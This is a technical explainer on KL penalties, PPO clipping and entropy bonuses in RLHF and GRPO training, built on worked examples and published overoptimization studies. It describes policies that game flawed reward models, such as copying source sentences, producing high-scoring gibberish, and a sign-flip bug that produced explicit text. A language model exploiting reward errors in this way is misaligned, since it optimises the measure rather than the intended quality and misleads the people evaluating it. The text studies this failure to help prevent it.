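1. **Which model supplies the second log-probability?** Look for where the program computes or stores it. A separate frozen model suggests a fixed prior. Probabilities saved when the responses were sampled suggest a trust region. If there is no second model and the term uses only the policy's own probabilities, it is probably an entropy bonus.
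2. **When does that model change?** If it never does, the term is a fixed-prior penalty, whatever its symbol. If it changes after every batch, the term limits updates. Resets every few hundred steps fall in between.
3. **Would the term still matter with one gradient step per batch?** A limit measured from the policy that has just generated the samples would not, as explained earlier, but a penalty toward a frozen model generally would, unless the program uses k1 as a loss.
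4. **Which two policies does the logged "KL" compare?** A log may contain one number for the distance from the frozen model and another for the size of the latest update.

TRL's PPO trainer is a good test case because it has both kinds of limit. According to Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* page, the second log-probability in the KL penalty comes from `ref_model`, which is a copy of the policy model unless the user supplies another. The coefficient `kl_coef` defaults to 0.05, and the penalty goes into the reward. This is a fixed-prior penalty, and it would still have an effect if the trainer took only one gradient step per batch.

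The `cliprange` setting, 0.2 by default, limits the ratio of the current policy's probabilities to the previous policy's. The default `num_ppo_epochs` is 4, so the optimizer goes over each batch four times and the clip can take effect.

The `kl_estimator` setting can be k1, the default, or k3. The page recommends k3, quoting the view that it "appears to be a strictly better estimator", but that view is about how accurately k3 measures the KL divergence. This trainer puts the estimate in the reward, where k3 gives the faulty gradient shown in the last column of the table above, so k1 is the safer choice.

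The log has two KL figures. `objective/kl` compares the current policy with the reference, and `policy/approxkl_avg` compares consecutive PPO policies. Hugging Face warns that they are not the same. In the four-response example, `objective/kl` would be about 0.5 and `policy/approxkl_avg` about 0.002. Many small steps in a consistent direction produce this combination, and it doesn't indicate a problem. If `policy/approxkl_avg` were 0.5, a single update would have moved the policy that far, and the learning rate would be the first thing to check.

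The trainer also logs entropy in two places, but its documented PPO settings include no coefficient for an entropy bonus, so the logged values are only measurements.

GRPO logs usually have a single metric called `kl`, which in TRL compares the policy with the reference model. Swift, another training library, records it only when β is nonzero. If `kl` is missing from a Swift log, the run had no fixed-prior penalty, and the policy may have moved far from the pretrained model with no record of it in the log.

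## What each term does when the reward is wrong

A reward model can overrate a bad response, as it does with D in the four-response example. Of the three terms, only the fixed-prior penalty keeps penalizing D for its low pretrained probability. This helps if the pretrained probabilities contain some information about where the reward model is wrong, and the argument for the penalty assumes they do.

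### The argument for staying close

A reward model learns from comparisons between responses sampled from the pretrained model. Its scores should be reliable for similar responses and may be badly wrong for very different ones. A policy that stays close to the pretrained model should therefore have little opportunity to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Ziegler and colleagues gave this as one purpose of their KL penalty, and Zheng and colleagues repeat it.

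Wang and colleagues prove a formal version. Let e(y) be the absolute difference between the measured and true rewards of a response. For any positive number λ,

E_π[e] ≤ ( KL(π||π_ref) + log E_ref[exp(λe)] ) / λ

where E_ref is an average over the pretrained model's responses. Training changes the right-hand side only through the KL divergence, so a limit on the divergence is also a limit on the average error.

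Suppose that D's true reward is 0 and the other three scores are correct. The error is then 3 for D and 0 for the rest, which averages 0.003 under the pretrained policy. At a divergence of 0.142, the best choice of λ (about 1.3) limits the average error to 0.146, so no policy within that divergence of the pretrained policy can produce D more than 4.9% of the time. At a divergence of 0.867, the limit on the average error rises to 0.59.

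The next table shows the true reward as the penalty weakens. The second column gives the number of exact previous-policy updates, with c = 1, that produce the same policy.

| Fixed prior, β | Previous-policy updates | KL from pretrained | Measured reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0.302 | 0.299 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.142 | 0.570 | 0.530 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 0.867 | 1.032 | 0.667 |
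| 1/3 | 3 | 3.446 | 2.047 | 0.406 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 6.035 | 2.807 | 0.091 |

The true reward more than doubles, then falls well below where it started, while the measured reward rises throughout. A fixed-prior penalty with β = 1/2 would hold the policy near the true reward's peak. But the measured reward doesn't show where that peak is, so choosing β requires some other check on quality.

### Where the premises are weak

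Reward models can be wrong even about the kind of response they learned from, because the labels can be wrong. Ziegler and colleagues told their labelers to penalize inaccurate summaries but not copied ones. Their summarization models learned to copy whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of comparisons, respectively. The researchers concluded that the labelers were not judging the quality they had been asked to judge, perhaps because copied text is quick to check. The KL penalty applied throughout training, but it did little to discourage copying because the pretrained model already copied sometimes. Sequence Tutor produced carbon-heavy molecules for the same reason.

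The second premise, that the pretrained model marks the reliable region, holds only if that model wrote the responses in the comparisons. It may fail for a reward model that someone else trained on other models' responses. It also becomes less accurate if labeling continues during training. In one version of their method, Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting labels on the current policy's responses and retrained the reward model 19 times. With 60,000 labels in each case, labelers preferred the resulting summaries to those from a policy trained with a fixed reward model 64% of the time on Reddit posts and 65% on news. Fresh labels made no clear difference on the style tasks, and the researchers warn that results varied considerably between training runs. If fresh labels do help, they extend the region where the reward model is reliable, so the pretrained model no longer marks where that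 region ends.

A small KL divergence also doesn't guarantee that every response is ordinary. The divergence is an average, so it can stay small even if the policy occasionally produces something extreme. The damage depends on how large the reward model's errors can get.

### Why the argument does not extend to the other two terms

A trust region moves with the policy, but the reward model usually stays fixed, and so does the region where it is reliable. In the table, the second update that uses the previous policy as its reference reaches the best true reward, and the next two lose nearly all of it, although the coefficient is the same each time. The argument would support a moving reference only if new human labels arrived as the reference moved.

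The uniform distribution contains no information about the reward model's training data. Almost every sequence of random tokens is gibberish that no labeler has seen, so an entropy bonus pulls the policy toward text the reward model has never had to judge. In the four-response example, a bonus with α = 1 gives a true reward of 0.205, which is lower than before training. (A very large α would give 0.5, but only because half of the four responses are good.)

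### Training without the fixed prior

Ziegler and colleagues published samples that show the differences between the three terms unusually clearly. They trained a model without a KL penalty to continue book excerpts, using the sentiment classifier described earlier as the reward. The model continued three unrelated excerpts with the same text, which began "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

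A second run added an entropy bonus with a target of 30 nats per continuation, or about 1.25 nats per token. The continuations no longer repeated one another, but they were still gibberish, with phrases such as "Love this ride instantly tightly". Both policies got an average score of about 8, which means the classifier was 99.97% sure the text was positive. Both runs used PPO with four passes over each batch, so PPO's clip was limiting the updates, but it did not prevent the failure either.

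The classifier was trained on Amazon reviews, so it was easy to exploit, and the researchers show only a few samples. But the result is what we would expect from the optima, because neither a trust region nor an entropy bonus gives the policy a lasting reason to write English.

A bug in the same project showed that the penalty can keep text fluent but can't correct a wrong reward. The bug reversed the sign of the reward but left the penalty pulling toward natural language. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write it whatever the prompt. The researchers described the output as "not gibberish but maximally bad".

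### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's measurements

Tracking true quality throughout training takes far more human judgments than researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton instead used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 comparisons, and smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on 90% of them. The researchers then optimized language models against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

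They used two methods of optimization. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they found that the gain in gold reward followed

d(a − b d) for best-of-n

d(a − b log d) for PPO

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. Both curves rise and then fall. By these formulas, best-of-n has lost its whole gain at four times the divergence of its peak, and PPO at about 7.4 times. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their curves fell more slowly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance, so staying near the data would not have made them reliable.

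Gao and colleagues explain the two constants by different kinds of error. If a proxy's score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high score partly selects for favorable noise. When the noise varies as much as the true reward, half of the apparent gain is real. The gold reward then rises more slowly than the proxy's score, but this kind of noise can't make it fall. They attribute the fall, and most of b, to the proxy's errors on responses unlike its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy would keep rewarding length after it had stopped helping.

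Most of the PPO runs in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" had no fixed-prior penalty. A separate experiment varied the penalty, with the policy and the proxy reward model at 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given divergence, a penalty raised the proxy reward but produced no measurable gain in gold reward. Its effect on the gold reward was like that of stopping early. The paper warns that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

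With exact updates, the algebra implies that a run without a fixed prior passes through the same policies that different values of β would converge to, as in the table above. Stopping that run early therefore gives the same policy, and so the same true reward, as a KL penalty that converges at the same divergence. Real PPO updates are not exact, which could explain the difference in proxy reward.

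The penalty doesn't seem to produce better policies than early stopping at a given distance from the prior. It does keep the policy at that distance if training continues, whereas early stopping requires someone to end the run in time. Both methods require a measure of true quality to choose the right distance.

Gao and colleagues also point out that PPO implicitly limits KL(π_old||π), even without a fixed-prior penalty. This limit makes the divergence from the initial policy grow much more slowly, and in their runs it seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty did, though they say they don't know why. Slower growth only delays the peak, and their unpenalized PPO runs still passed it. The divergence in those runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, as expected when small updates keep moving the policy in a consistent direction.

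A divergence that is safe for one method may be unsafe for another. PPO diverged far more than best-of-n did to reach the same gold reward. Policy size mattered less. The gold reward peaked at nearly the same divergence for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

They also calculate how much fresh labels might help. If training consists of k rounds, each with a new reward model, the final gold reward increases by b d log k, assuming that the constants a and b stay the same and that the distances d from each round add up. Under these assumptions, new labels recover only the part of the loss that comes from unfamiliar responses, because the reward model is still noisy in every round.

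### Later experiments

Zheng and colleagues were studying stability when they called constraints on the policy the key to making PPO work, so their claim only seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues. In the comparison described earlier, a KL penalty or an entropy bonus kept their chat model from breaking down, but that doesn't show that either one improves true quality at a given divergence. They recommend watching the KL divergence, the response length and the perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable the text is), because these are better signs of trouble than the reward. In course slides, Lambert likewise notes that the reward can keep climbing while other evaluations peak and decline.

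Quality also rises and then falls in methods that train no separate reward model. These direct alignment algorithms fit the policy to the human comparisons themselves, using a loss derived from an objective with a KL penalty. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measures quality by GPT-4's judgments and reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for PPO fits the results well. Correcting for response length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

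In 2026, Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model of half a billion parameters, a learned reward and a separate reward model as the judge. They kept the clip but used no fixed-prior penalty. Averaged over five seeds, the judge's score for PPO peaked at 1.20 above the starting model, at a divergence of 27 nats, and its score for GRPO peaked at 1.27 above, at 39 nats. Both scores fell with further training, which is direct evidence that clipping does not prevent overoptimization.

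Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they argue, the largest possible gain in true reward grows in proportion to

√( min(log M, K) )

Their theory treats the true rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons include at most 2M responses and provide information only about those, and the expected maximum of 2M normal draws grows with the square root of log M. A separate argument, using the same inequality as Wang and colleagues' error bound, gives the limit from K. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, so ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats.

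Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they recorded the highest true reward reached at any strength of optimization. The rule fitted closely, with an R² of about 0.95 or more in all ten settings, including some where a third of the labels had been randomly reversed. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse, but log M without the square root fitted almost as well.

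None of these tests involved reinforcement learning. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and also computed the tilted policy over 8,192 sampled responses per prompt. The second method applies the fixed-prior optimum directly to the samples, so incomplete training can't explain its results. Their theory is better at explaining why the gain levels off than why it falls. In the construction behind their guarantee, the proxy is the best possible estimate from the labels, so extra divergence adds nothing but does no harm.

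It is also hard to get a specific budget from the rule. Log 5,000 is 8.5, which falls between the budgets of 6 and 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues chose for style tasks with 5,000 comparisons. But the full formula multiplies M by the unknown fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and reinforcement learning can use much more divergence, as the peaks at 27 and 39 nats show.

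Ackermann and colleagues' experiments with resets suggest that distance from the initial model isn't the only thing that matters, since on one of their models no fixed β matched the resets. But resets did not help every model, so this qualifies Gao and colleagues' finding but doesn't overturn it.

### When a small divergence permits a huge error

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the argument for staying close can fail completely. (Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it.) They write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare under the pretrained model. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0,

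exp(tx) Pr(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. If the measured reward is heavy-tailed, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average measured reward above M and a KL divergence from the pretrained model below ε.

The proof constructs such a policy by raising the probability of responses with rewards above a high threshold t to c/t, while otherwise leaving relative frequencies unchanged. These responses alone contribute at least c to the average reward. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the log of the factor by which their probability increased. With a heavy tail, this log grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases.

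Here is the cost of adding about 10 to the average reward in this way, for two possible tails:

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL cost if Pr(X > t) = 1/t² | KL cost if Pr(X > t) = exp(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.082 | 9.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00015 | 10.00 |

With the heavy tail, the policy behaves like the pretrained model 99,999 times in 100,000 and gets all its gain from the one remaining response. If the true value V has a light tail, a policy that barely diverges from the pretrained model can have an arbitrarily high measured reward with almost no gain in true value. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem also applies to language models, because adding a token changes the text in a predictable way and the reward depends only on the finished text.

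The result is consistent with Wang and colleagues' bound on the error e. That bound includes the average of exp(λe) under the pretrained model. For a heavy-tailed error, this average is infinite for every λ, so the bound doesn't limit the error, however small the divergence.

The conclusion reverses if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit. Weakening the KL penalty then raises the true value without limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors probably violate it. In the four-response example every error is bounded, but a weak penalty still ruins the policy because the error is concentrated on one worthless response.

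One test of whether real reward models have heavy-tailed scores used a model with seven billion parameters. Its scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked approximately normal, which means light-tailed. Its scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens, which a strong entropy bonus would produce, were harder to classify and had a heavier tail than a normal distribution.

Since random sampling rarely finds extreme cases, they also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence from the prior and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Their search found nothing like the catastrophic policy for this reward model.

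The theorem also shows only that bad policies with high scores exist, not that training will find them. A language model with a limited response length has finitely many responses, so its rewards can't be strictly heavy-tailed, though they could behave that way over a wide range. Limiting the reward removes the problem. If errors lie between 0 and 1, for example, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.02 can raise the average error by at most 0.1. Kwa and colleagues conclude more generally that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does with imperfect rewards, and that the reward models' light tails must be part of the explanation.

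### Restricting the policy or repairing the reward

Wang and colleagues object to the fixed-prior penalty for a different reason. Penalizing the divergence amounts to maximizing the same wrong reward over a smaller set of policies, which only limits the damage. They therefore call the penalty a "last-resort hedge" and would rather correct the reward.

The correction assumes that, for each prompt, the scores may be wrong by a total of δ. It looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, the gap between its reward and that of the best policy under the same corrected scores. The method adds a bonus to the rewards of sampled responses and leaves the rest of GRPO unchanged, including the clip. The version that raises δ as the policy drifts from the initial model peaked at 1.43 on the judge's scale, compared with 1.27 for GRPO. BSPO, a method that discourages responses unlike the familiar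 data, peaked at 0.96, which suggests that staying in the reliable region is not enough.

No method in this comparison used an ordinary fixed-prior penalty, so the experiment doesn't show that repairing the reward works better than penalizing divergence. Wang and colleagues also observe that all the methods can deteriorate after drifting too far, so their correction doesn't remove the need to decide when to stop training.

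The correction also relies on the reward model ranking responses fairly well. In the four-response example with δ = 8, the exact solution gives D a probability of 0.469, B and C 0.219 each, and A 0.094. D is still the most likely response because it has the highest score and the solution ignores pretrained probabilities. As δ grows, the policy approaches the uniform distribution, much as it would with a large entropy bonus. When the highest-scoring response is the mistake, the low probability the pretrained model assigns to it is useful information. Wang and colleagues use some of that information indirectly, by letting the divergence from the initial model determine how much to distrust the reward.

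### Why many reasoning runs drop the fixed prior and keep the clip

When a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem, the argument for the fixed-prior penalty loses most of its force. The checker compares the final answer with the correct one, and this works equally well whether or not the pretrained model would have written the solution. There is no region of familiar responses outside which the checker becomes unreliable. The reward is also bounded, so the heavy-tailed failure can't occur. (A checker can still be wrong about what matters, for instance by giving full marks to a right answer with faulty reasoning.)

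Two projects from 2025 made training without a KL penalty prominent. According to Wang and colleagues, Open-Reasoner-Zero improved reasoning with ordinary PPO, rule-based rewards and no KL penalty. DAPO removed the penalty from GRPO-style training on long reasoning chains, on the grounds that a large divergence from the initial model is acceptable if it improves reasoning. The practice has since become common, as Jin and colleagues' runs and the documentation for TRL and Unsloth show.

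The penalty to a fixed prior can limit improvement when the reward is right. Suppose D in the four-response example really is worth 3, perhaps because it is a correct proof that the pretrained model almost never finds. With β = 1, the policy converges to an average true reward of 0.570, while five previous-policy updates without a fixed prior raise it to 2.973. The policies and measured rewards are the same as before, but now the penalty prevents nearly all of the possible improvement. Vassoyan and colleagues saw a similar effect in their addition experiments, where the standard penalty often undid progress on the few tokens that mattered most. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation needed to run a frozen reference model.

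Training still needs a limit on each update, because outdated samples can mislead the optimizer even if every reward is correct. The need for the clip depends on how old the samples are, so programs that take one gradient step on each fresh batch can also do without it. The decision about the fixed prior depends on how far to trust the reward.

Even with a reliable checker, the penalty may have been preserving things the checker doesn't measure, such as variety. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, a KL penalty partly preserved variety. But a weak penalty may do little to preserve it, because the optimal policy under that penalty can be nearly deterministic.

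The other is skill at tasks outside the training set. A mathematics checker gives no reward for remembering how to translate or write a letter. In the work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal mentioned earlier, forgetting closely tracked KL(initial||trained), measured on the new task. The clip limits only the change at each update, so without a penalty toward a fixed prior, this divergence can keep growing while accuracy in mathematics improves. The usual RLHF penalty would limit it only indirectly, because that penalty uses KL(trained||initial).
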